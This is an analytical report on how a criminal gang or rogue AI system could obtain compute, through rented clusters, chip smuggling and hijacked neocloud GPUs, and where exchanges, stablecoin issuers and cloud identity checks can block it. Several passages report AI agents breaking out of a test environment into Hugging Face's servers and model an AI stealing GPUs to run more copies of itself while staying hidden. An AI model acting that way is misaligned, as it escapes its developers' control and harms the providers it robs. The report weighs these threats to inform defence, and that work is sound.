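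A $500 million training run that lasts 90 days would use about 24,300 B200s at once. Clusters that large are hard to rent. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Musk's statement in early December that rents for large clusters with fast links were rising sharply. Customers who wanted at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough capacity, even at a premium. Meanwhile, prices were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast links. Musk's company SpaceX rents out such clusters and benefits if customers believe they are scarce, so this is weak evidence on its own. The split is plausible, though, because many customers can use a few hundred separate chips, while a big training run needs a large cluster.

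Other AI companies have already reserved much of the large-scale capacity. In theCUBE's interview *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, Nanos attributes supply constraints to strong demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. The interview is about smaller GPU clouds, often called neoclouds, which compete with larger providers such as Amazon and Google. Their customers include start-ups as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft.

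Electricity limits supply too. CFi warns that chip makers may soon produce more chips than data centres can install. A buyer with $1 billion could then have chips but nowhere to run them. About 11,000 B200s need 20 megawatts, more than most existing buildings can supply, and an electricity company may take years to provide a new connection of that size.

A buyer could avoid the shortage of large clusters by placing many small orders. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 GPU clouds. Spread evenly among them, 12,000 B200s would come to about 57 each, an unremarkable order for most providers. This works for running separate copies of an AI system, which have little need to communicate, but not for a large training run. It also requires 209 accounts, any of which could face an identity check or a rejected payment.

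An order of that size would probably not push up prices across the whole market. Sizov reports an estimate by Finn Puklowski, who runs the neocloud General Compute, that perhaps one gigawatt of computing power could return to the market after new American rules cut off Chinese customers. That is enough for about 550,000 B200s, or 46 times the $1 billion order, yet Ornn had seen only a slight, one-off fall in hourly rents. The order would have a much larger effect on the few providers with thousands of linked chips to spare, and they would notice a new customer who wanted all of those chips at once.

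### Shortage and slack in 2026

How long a buyer must wait for compute depends on when they order. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis described GPUs as widely available from more than 100 clouds. By the second quarter of 2026 the market had tightened, as the title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) indicates. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. GPU rents still rose in autumn 2026, which suggests that demand grew even faster than supply.

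Signs of spare supply appeared in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Brokers told The Information, for *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over servers they had reserved. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was returning chips to SpaceX with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour.

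These reports seem to conflict with the price indices, which were higher than three months earlier. But indices average many transactions and may be slow to show unsold stock. SpaceX's new price was still above every index price for the B200, so the cut may reflect how high its old price was more than a general glut. Steve Howe, head of research at the price-tracking company Silicon Data, told reporters that several weeks after the new rules he had seen no evidence of an effect on demand. Puklowski thought the returning capacity was too small to cause an extreme glut.

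Slack would help an outsider by lowering the price and making sellers keener to accept unfamiliar customers. A start-up that is losing money on reserved servers may ask fewer questions than a large cloud company. Even then, a seller can hand over a big cluster only when its current user leaves, which could take three months if the contract requires 90 days' notice. With that wait, a loop that depends on such clusters would complete at most four turns a year, and its gain would have to be at least 1.37 per turn to keep pace with companies whose compute grows 3.5-fold a year.

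### What buyers pay when the law is in the way

Chinese buyers are an example of customers who have money but no lawful access to advanced AI chips, because the United States restricts exports of those chips to China. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

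That is about $20 million a month, including chips that never arrived. At $30,000 each, that would be about 670 chips a month. At that pace, a buyer would need more than four years to spend $1 billion on chips. Several smugglers could work in parallel, but each additional one might be caught or inform on the others.

Smuggled chips also seem to be expensive. According to EconoTimes, documents filed in China show that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips served as security for a $14 million loan. The documents connect the rack to a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed, a company accused of smuggling advanced chips into China. If the rack was worth at least as much as the loan, as lenders usually require, each chip was worth $194,000 or more, over three times the $58,000 calculated for a B200. But the GB300 is a newer and more expensive chip, and the lender may have had other guarantees, so the premium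 for smuggled chips could be much smaller.

A chip bought at three times the normal price takes three times as long to pay for itself. A B200 that would normally earn back its cost in nine months would need more than two years, and by then newer chips would have reduced what it could earn.

Renting chips in a third country is a simpler way around an export ban, since the hardware never enters the restricted country. The American rules of November 2026 targeted this kind of remote access. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to hold back server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. It also reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI might have to postpone its GLM-5.5 model from November to 2027, and that the gap between new models at Moonshot, another Chinese developer, could grow from six months to 12 or more. Both companies have experienced staff and plenty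 of lawful income, so money does not always buy compute on time.

A criminal in a country without such restrictions has an easier task than a Chinese company, because they can legally buy ordinary chips or rent computing power. The seller may never learn that the money was stolen. The prices and delays seen in smuggling are therefore closer to an upper limit, and would apply mainly if sellers began to check criminals and AI systems as carefully as they now check Chinese buyers.

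### Stealing compute

A hacker can get compute without cashing out or buying anything by taking over computers that someone else pays for. Criminals have done this for years to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig estimated in its *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* that one group had mined about $8,100 in coins on hijacked cloud accounts, while the victims' bills came to more than $430,000, or about $53 for every $1 the group earned.

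Fraud can return more per dollar of compute than hijacking. In 2021, Charles Parks of Nebraska used invented company names to open accounts with two cloud providers, then ran up more than $3.5 million in unpaid bills. According to the US Department of Justice, he mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, or about 28 cents for each dollar of compute. He was later sentenced to prison.

These yields are low because mining makes poor use of most cloud computers. An AI system that runs copies of itself on hijacked GPUs loses much less of their value. If the GPUs rent for $430,000, it gets roughly $430,000 worth of compute. A thief who keeps half of the stolen coins would have to steal $860,000 worth to buy the same amount.

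AI systems may seek extra compute even if expansion is not their goal. Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's research, points out that developers usually give models a compute budget and tell them to finish a task before it runs out. Extra compute makes success more likely, and training rewards success. He considers this the main reason that models in mid-2026 might run unauthorised copies of themselves.

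The idea became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing broke out of their restricted environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) dates the start of the break-in to July 9. Two days later the agents had administrator control of several groups of servers, and on July 13 Hugging Face detected and contained them. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, not for computers to run on. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts the incident as both a break-out and a break-in, but treats full escape, in which an AI system gets entirely beyond its developer's control, as still hypothetical.

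Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded, responded with a short public warning. According to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*, he warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that the next AI agents that successfully go rogue will try to take one over to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to improve their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help. MindStudio adds that many AI start-ups have recently started renting out GPUs, which increases the number of inexperienced providers.

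Tests support Sutskever's view of neocloud security. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues examined 32 clusters from 25 providers and found many simple weaknesses, some publicly known for over three years. At some providers they could see information about other customers, including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. At one, they set up two customer accounts and combined several flaws to run programs on one account's machines from the other. They found only one neocloud that pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

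Breaking into one customer's machines is still much easier than taking over a whole neocloud without anyone noticing. Most GPUs in a busy cluster are already running a customer's jobs, and that customer will complain if the jobs slow down or stop. Unsold servers would be a better target, because no customer would notice. The largest AI companies also reduce the risk by renting whole physical machines and giving the neocloud's staff little access to them.

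If an AI system steals compute to steal more, its loop gain is the number of GPU-hours it steals for each GPU-hour it uses. Suppose its copies use 10,000 GPU-hours to find a way into a neocloud, then control 1,000 GPUs there for four days, about as long as the agents were inside Hugging Face. They get 96,000 GPU-hours, a gain of 9.6 in perhaps a week or two. No measured return from hacking, trading or paid work is close to that after losses.

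But the AI system may not be able to use the same flaw twice. All the providers that Nanos and colleagues warned fixed the problems, or confirmed that they were fixing them, within the 90 days allowed. If the AI system broke into each of the 209 clouds once, with the same result every time, it would collect about 20 million GPU-hours. At $9.52 each, they would be worth $191 million, less than a fifth of the $1 billion budget. It could get more by staying hidden for months or by taking over larger clusters, and less if the first few break-ins prompted the other providers to secure their systems.

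## What extra compute buys: more copies or better models

Anyone who rents or steals GPU-hours has to decide what to run on them. The fictional thief ran more copies of the same AI system. The thief could also let each copy think longer, fine-tune the model (continue its training on examples of one kind of work), train a new model from scratch, or wait for someone else to release a better one.

The scales and delays in this table are rough estimates for someone using open-weight models.

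| Option | Smallest useful scale | Delay | Other inputs | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | One server with 8 GPUs | Minutes | Enough separate work | Almost proportional on separate targets, much less on a shared task |
| Longer thinking | No extra chips | Minutes to hours per task | A way to recognise a good answer | Large in some maths and programming, small or negative in other work |
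| Fine-tuning | One GPU for a small model, several servers for a large one | Days to weeks | Examples or automatic scoring, some expertise | Possibly large, but mostly in one skill |
| Training a frontier model | Tens of thousands of linked GPUs | Three months or more, plus preparation | Data, researchers, many experiments | Broad, until others catch up |
| Waiting | None | Months | Another developer's release | Broad, but everyone gets it |

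Memory requirements make the server in the first row the minimum. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, and a B200 holds about 180 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six of them. B200s usually come in servers of eight, and one server would rent for about $76 an hour at late-2026 prices. It can work on many tasks at once, so it can run many copies of an agent.

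### Why four times the copies may do only twice the work

In a simple model, output is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of copies and λ (lambda) is an elasticity, usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, doubling the number of copies doubles the output, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many copies. With λ at 0.5, a hundred copies produce ten times as much as one, and the hundredth adds about a twentieth of what the first produced.

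A low λ severely limits a resource loop. In the earlier example, where R(next) = 3 × R^0.8, growth stopped at 243 units. If the exponent is 0.5 instead of 0.8, growth stops at 9 units. If a unit is $100,000, the ceiling falls from $24.3 million to $900,000.

Tadepalli applies the same exponent to AI research, where people or AI systems working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries and uses an assumed, not measured, exponent of 0.5 for research compute.

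The value of λ depends on the task. Copies that each check a different smart contract hardly affect each other, so λ should stay close to 1 until the contracts run out. Copies that attack the same company's network are likely to try the same things, and each may have to wait for another's results.

### Repeated attempts and longer thinking

The easiest way to use extra compute on one task is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

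1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success and twenty give 88%, so the second ten add much less than the first.

Repeated attempts also require a way to tell which one succeeded. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five inexpensive models 100 programming problems each. The models solved 419 of the 500 cases when they answered once. When each model wrote three programs and kept the one that passed the most examples in the problem statement, the total rose to 453. When each model read its own three programs and chose one, the total fell to 376. Much of that loss came from models that failed to return a usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases would have added 61 correct solutions.

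Extra attempts helped much less with tasks in simulated apps, where an agent can't undo its actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 49% of these tasks normally and 51% when it first compared two plans. When it stopped every two steps to review its work, it completed only 34%.

Feedback from outside the model can be more useful than more reasoning. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 15 hard programming tasks. With 5,000 tokens per task, one long chain of reasoning solved 73%, separate attempts solved 78%, and a loop that let the model revise its code after feedback solved 93%. With 20,000 tokens, the loop solved almost all the tasks. With only 1,000, separate attempts solved 80% and the loop solved 58%, presumably because there was little room for revision.

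A hacker can get this kind of feedback by attacking a copy of a blockchain, where a failed attack uses up only compute. Someone laundering stolen coins gets much less feedback. An exchange may freeze the coins without explaining why, and the thief cannot try again with them.

On longer tasks, an agent also has to choose between continuing and starting over. For *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on 14 open-ended problems for up to 100 million tokens per session. They rated each agent's best solution so far on the chess Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, because an agent that makes ten times as many attempts as a rival has the best result ten times out of eleven.

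The four agents initially improved faster than independent attempts would have, but all of them improved more slowly at the largest budgets. One likely reason is that an agent commits to an approach early and then keeps refining it. On a puzzle about packing shapes, three sessions of 33 million tokens beat one session of 100 million by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. They beat ten short sessions by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%.

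In one programming contest, the ten best human contestants were still improving after several days and overtook the agents, which had levelled off. A criminal group with a few skilled people might therefore get more from its compute on a long, difficult break-in than an AI system working alone would.

An older model can sometimes match a newer one by thinking longer, but at a higher cost. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.0 did about as well as its successor, Opus 5.5, when a modified set-up made it think much more between experiments, but it cost 42% more in total.

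### Teams of agents

Agents can also divide a task among themselves. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested AI agents on building complete programs, either alone or with helpers that the main agent could start and direct. The main agent typically started seven to ten helpers.

| Model and set-up | Hidden tests passed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 76.2% | $5.69 |
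| GPT-5.6 Sol with helpers | 77.4% | $18.32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 79.5% | $5.50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with helpers | 84.2% | $14.30 |

These averages cover 30 randomly chosen tasks, and one task accounts for more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain. The costs use the same token prices for both models. An agent working alone did at least as well as a team for the same money.

Helpers were more useful on hard tasks, partly because a single agent tended to stop checking its work too early. On one database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with helpers. But it reached 75% alone when given a one-sentence instruction to explore the original program first. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% alone without that instruction. On this tool, using a better model improved results more than adding helpers did, and so did using a better prompt when spending was the same.

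Teams of agents can save time. On tasks where the tests checked each part of the program separately, a GPT-5.6 Sol team passed 47% of the tests after five minutes, while a single agent passed 17%. That speed could decide a race between hackers to exploit the same flaw, but it would hardly affect the growth of a loop in which cashing out takes months.

Agents that don't know about each other do much worse. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different changes to make to the same code. When the changes conflicted but could be reconciled, a single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both tasks satisfied both requests 62% of the time, while two agents given one task each did so 16% of the time. When the changes only had to work together, the single agent succeeded 86% of the time and the pair 57%. Letting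 the agents send messages recovered only a little of the loss, because they often read messages too late or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Someone who controls all the copies can avoid much of this by giving connected tasks to one agent.

Results also depend on how the work is divided. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), teams in the coding tool Claude Code were the fastest and cheapest on one benchmark, but they passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than when the work was done step by step. A method that kept closely related code together improved speed, cost and quality.

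The most systematic comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, giving teams and single agents the same compute. A team with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. On a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models are from 2025, so that threshold may have changed, but teams probably still help more with divisible work than with sequential work.

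By this measure, searching thousands of programs for flaws suits a team. Moving through one well-defended network is more like the planning game, because each step depends on what the previous one revealed.

Another problem is that copies of the same model tend to give the same answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, calculate an effective team size,

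N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ (rho) measures how strongly the agents' answers agree. For 30 agents and ρ = 0.85, the result is about 1.2. That is roughly what they found for small models debating hard multiple-choice questions. On maths problems, 30 agents that reviewed only their own answers had an effective size of about six, but debating reduced it to 1.8. Mixing different models helped. Effective size measures the variety of answers, not their value, but variety is what a hacker needs after the obvious attacks have failed.

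Large teams of agents can also use much of their compute to read each other's messages. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use rose with the square of the number of agents, so eight agents would use about 64 times as many tokens as one. On logic problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, fell by 27% as the team grew from one agent to eight.

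### When a better model is worth training

An actor pays for training once and for inference on every task. For n tasks, the total cost is

T + cn,

where T is the cost of training and c the inference cost per task. Training is therefore most valuable to someone with a great many similar tasks.

A shortage of targets can make fine-tuning a poor investment, as the smart contracts from the earlier test show. GPT-5 could check about 475 new contracts a month at $1.22 each. If the thief spent $50,000 fine-tuning a model to do the same job for half the price, the savings would be about $290 a month, and recovering the money would take 14 years. If the new model also found twice as much money in flaws, it would bring in another $620 or so a month before cashing out. Neither improvement justifies the cost. Fine-tuning would make sense only if the new model could rob larger contracts that existing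 models can't.

Making a model more reliable through training also takes a lot of compute. According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under a standard scaling law. By comparison, if a model fails 20% of the time for reasons that vary from one attempt to the next, a second attempt cuts the failure rate to 4%. This works only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, and it doesn't help with problems the model can never solve.

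On difficult maths problems, extra inference closed only part of the gap between a cheap model and a strong one. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 77% to 87% with up to four times its normal token budget, at 18 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 95% in a single attempt for 10 cents. Renting a strong model can therefore be cheaper than running extra inference on a weak one, because the strong model's developer has already paid for the training. But the stronger model isn't always worth the price. On the programming problems, Flash solved 99% in a single attempt at less than half of Opus 5.5's cost.

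Fine-tuning can start small. The eight research tasks in TasteVal include fine-tuning and training small language models. Each task allows 40 hours on one H100, which would cost $118 to rent at $2.95 an hour. The work also takes skill, some of which AI systems can now supply. Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results with less than half their computing time on average. A typical Opus run cost $282, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

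These tasks came with quick, accurate scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the older Opus 5.0 was only about half as efficient. Hacking can also be scored clearly, so a gang could probably improve a model's hacking this way, but it would have more trouble scoring practice conversations with a money launderer.

Fine-tuning on a single problem can quickly bring diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues tried it on the packing puzzle with a small open-weight model, updating its weights after each batch of attempts. The model briefly improved faster than independent attempts would have, then slowed to about the same rate.

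Developing a frontier model costs much more than its final training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, leaving 10% for final runs. At that ratio, a $1 billion budget would leave $100 million for the final run, a fifth of the $500 million that a frontier run costs. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. An outsider who copied published methods could skip many experiments, but would probably end up with a model no better than those already available for download.

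### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

If AI systems can do research, a company with a fixed number of chips might make up for running few experiments by choosing them more carefully. Sceptics reply that ideas must eventually be tested, which takes compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They model research effort F as

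F = [γK^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, human or AI, and γ (gamma) sets their relative importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually limits research, however much labour a company adds.

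The basic version of the model gives σ = 2.58. If both inputs are equally important, ten times as much labour with the same chips would increase research effort about 4.6-fold. The alternative version counts K as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives σ = −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, ten times as much labour with the same chips would not increase research effort.

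The two versions differ because they measure the price of research differently. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it, as if it were replacing workers. But their models grew so fast that the price of a nearly full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

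The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. The estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much, though it may define research differently. A constant error in this ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results, especially the second.

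TasteVal provides some evidence that good judgment can reduce the compute needed for experiments, since Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the experts. But its experiments ran on a single chip, so the same may not hold near the frontier. The models also relied mostly on known methods. In 540 of their submissions, no component was new to the research literature.

How much a gang or an AI system acting alone can achieve with AI labour depends on its goal. Small experiments can teach it a lot about adapting an open-weight model, so AI labour may be enough for substantial progress there. Overtaking the leading companies may require experiments on a scale that only those companies can afford.

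### Cheaper work and new abilities

Progress in Tadepalli's model sustains itself only if AI gains both capability (the share of research tasks it can do) and efficiency (the work it does per unit of compute). Doing better work on a task that AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little compute for some tasks, but people still have to do the rest, and their speed limits the whole process. If only capability improves, the same chips must cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out experimental compute, so a shortage of experiments could stop progress even when both efficiency and capability improve.

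A thief faces a similar trade-off. A model that can launder money as well as find flaws saves the thief from hiring people, but it uses chips that could have been used to search for flaws.

More copies also help least with increasing capability. Tadepalli notes that standard growth models treat enough weak researchers as equivalent to one strong researcher. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Similarly, if a model can't deceive a bank employee, a thousand copies of it may all fail too.

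### Whether one skill improves the others

Extra compute could make a system better at hacking without making it better at logistics or persuasion. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which increase economic output. In their model, narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones don't if ordinary scaling is enough for algorithm design but other kinds of work lack good training data.

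Improving one part of a process also has a limited effect on the whole. Cunningham and colleagues consider an AI system that needs two processes and whose total compute use is the sum of theirs. If each uses half the compute and one becomes ten times as efficient, the whole system becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process needed no compute at all, overall efficiency would only double. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts that fade once the unimproved part uses most of the compute.

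Tests by Yang and colleagues also found uneven abilities in today's models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat Claude Opus 5.5 at programming, 99% to 93%, but completed only 49% of the tasks in simulated apps, compared with 93% for Opus 5.5. These figures can't show how further training in one skill affects the others. A direct test would be to train a model only on hacking and measure its other abilities before and after.

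Hiring people or renting other models could give an operation the skills it lacks much faster than training would. But it brings back people and companies that can refuse, inform the police or demand a larger share.

### Waiting for the next open-weight model

The cheapest way to get a better model is to download a newer open-weight one, which requires no loop. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, so a gang of hackers relying on open-weight models would be further behind.

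Waiting a few months can help as much as a few turns of a successful loop. On TasteVal, the compute efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If open-weight models keep following with a constant lag, someone who only downloads them gets the same doubling slightly later. Over the same three months, a loop with a gain of 1.5 and a 30-day cycle increases the number of copies 3.4-fold, but at λ = 0.5 this raises output only 1.8-fold. The loop beats waiting only if λ is above about 0.57.

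This comparison is rough because TasteVal measures research skill and the true doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months. The two approaches also work together, since an actor with more chips can run more copies of each new model. But rapid progress makes custom training less attractive, because a gang that spends two months fine-tuning a model may find that the next free release is just as good.

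Everyone else gets the new model too, including the defenders and rivals who already limit what an actor can earn. The model may even reduce a loop's gain if it helps defenders more than attackers.

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. Fogelson and colleagues show mathematically that the gap between big and small spenders eventually disappears on any measure with an upper limit, such as the share of a fixed set of tasks completed. The gap can persist or grow on a measure without a limit, such as the length of the longest task a model can do. For example, a thief who has to pass a particular identity check only needs a good enough model, and a free one will probably be good enough eventually. But a thief who has to find flaws before a defender does will stay at a disadvantage while the defender has a better model.

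Free upgrades also depend on other people's progress. In Gan's model, a country six months behind the leader initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy. Those numbers are assumptions about countries. A gang that does no research would depend on others for all of its progress. If developers stopped publishing their weights, the gang would have to keep using the last model it had downloaded, or find the money, chips and researchers to train the next one.

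## Where the chain can be blocked: exchanges, cloud providers and identity checks

Most resource loops depend on companies that can refuse to take part. An exchange can turn away stolen coins, and a cloud provider can turn away a customer. How much a refusal slows a loop depends on five things:

- the share of transactions that pass through the chokepoint;
- who has the power to stop them;
- how quickly that person or company can act;
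- how much evidence they need first;
- how good the actor's next-best route is.

The effect of blocking one route depends on the next-best route. Suppose the fictional thief can sell coins to any of five brokers, who all pay 50 cents on the dollar. If the police close one, the thief goes to another, and the loop gain stays at 1.5. If they close all five and the next-best buyer pays 40 cents, the gain falls to 1.2 and the doubling time rises from 51 days to 114. Closing one broker does matter when the thief has more coins to sell than the other four can buy. If each broker can buy only $10 million of coins a month, a thief selling $50 million loses a fifth of those sales, while one selling $100,000 loses nothing.

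A chokepoint can also slow a loop without lowering its gain. If an exchange holds every deposit for 30 days before paying out, the thief's cycle lengthens from 30 days to 60, and the doubling time rises from 51 days to 103. Checks can also expose the thief, and a 10% chance of arrest in each cycle leaves only a 28% chance of completing 12 cycles. An AI system that runs as many copies, each with its own accounts, might instead lose a tenth of its copies each cycle, which would cut its gain from 1.5 to 1.35.

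### Exchanges and alert networks

In the United States, a cryptocurrency exchange must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, and most states also require a licence. The exchange has to identify its customers, watch for suspicious transactions and report them. An exchange that ignores these duties risks fines and the loss of its licence.

Such rules have little effect until someone enforces them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the example of the first US rule requiring banks to report large transactions. Regulators did not enforce it between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion. Some customers avoided the reporting threshold of $10,000 a day by splitting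 larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring that later became a crime.

Exchanges also have to follow the travel rule. When one exchange sends a customer's coins to another, it must pass on the names of the sender and the recipient, so that both companies can check them against sanctions lists. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommends this for transfers above $1,000, and the American threshold is $3,000. The rule doesn't cover transfers between two private wallets, because no company handles them. It therefore affects a thief only after the coins have reached an exchange, which has already had a chance to recognise them as stolen.

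Exchanges recognise stolen coins sooner if they share warnings. TRM Labs (2025) describes Beacon Network, a system it launched for this purpose. Vetted police officers, security researchers and some member companies can flag an address linked to a crime. The software follows the coins from that address, labels the wallets they reach and alerts a member exchange as soon as any of the coins arrive at it. The exchange can then hold the deposit before the customer withdraws it. TRM Labs presents the network as a response to the Bybit theft, whose proceeds passed through more than 10,000 transactions in the first month.

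Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said in October 2026 that the participants include 100 law enforcement agencies and handle about 85% of trading volume on centralised exchanges, which are run by companies (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

A network that covers 85% of trading may stop less than 85% of stolen coins, because a thief can choose to sell on exchanges outside it. If all exchanges together trade $1 trillion a month, those outside the network trade $150 billion, and a thief selling $100 million a month would add less than 0.1% to that. But trading volume overstates how much an exchange can pay out, because traders may swap the same coins many times a day. A small exchange also needs a bank to pay out dollars, and the bank may close the exchange's account. Redbord expects recovery to become harder once coins reach smaller exchanges and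 private brokers, which suggests that thieves usually turn to these when they can't use the network's exchanges.

Members of the Beacon Network differ in how strictly they act. Joining is free and voluntary, according to The Block's *Binance, Coinbase among first members to join TRM Lab's crime-stopped Beacon Network* (2025). TRM Labs' *What is Beacon Network?* describes the response to an alert as risk-based, so each exchange has some freedom in how it responds. The founding members include HTX, where a man who launders cryptocurrency for North Korea had an account, so membership is weak evidence that an exchange is strict.

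### Stablecoin issuers

An issuer can freeze its stablecoin in any wallet, so a thief who holds that coin can't avoid a freeze by choosing a different exchange. The thief can escape it by swapping the coins for ether or bitcoin before the issuer acts. After the Binance theft, Tether and Circle acted within roughly an hour. A thief with $100,000 in stablecoins could swap them all in a minute or two, but a thief with $1 billion would get a much worse price by swapping that fast. Freezing is therefore a much stronger barrier to a few huge thefts than to many small ones.

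The issuers' response also depends on somebody noticing the theft. An exchange that sees its wallets empty can call the issuers at once, but nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days, so even an instant response would have come six days late.

The GENIUS Act, which Donald Trump signed in July 2025, will require issuers of dollar stablecoins to have the technical ability to freeze coins when a court or federal agency lawfully orders it. American exchanges may offer coins from foreign issuers such as Tether only if those issuers are able and willing to obey such orders. The act takes effect by January 18, 2027 at the latest. In July 2026, FinCEN still had rules to implement the act on its agenda, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026).

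The act requires issuers to obey orders but doesn't require them to freeze coins on their own initiative. Courts rarely issue an order within an hour, so freezing coins as quickly as after the Binance theft depends on the issuers' own policies, which they could change. According to EconoTimes, Redbord also says that issuers and exchanges may need a subpoena or warrant before they can secure stolen assets for the authorities. Even if that legal process is slower, a quick freeze would still take the money out of the loop.

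An issuer that acts on little evidence may freeze lawful users' coins by mistake. Waiting for proof reduces these mistakes but gives thieves more time.

### What cloud providers have to check

In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that American cloud providers did not have to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that controls American exports, decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover selling cloud computing, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

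Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers vet large customers much as banks vet theirs. A provider would record a company's registration, directors and real owners, check these against official registers, and report high-risk customers to the government. One warning sign they suggested is money of unclear origin, which would apply to someone spending the proceeds of a theft.

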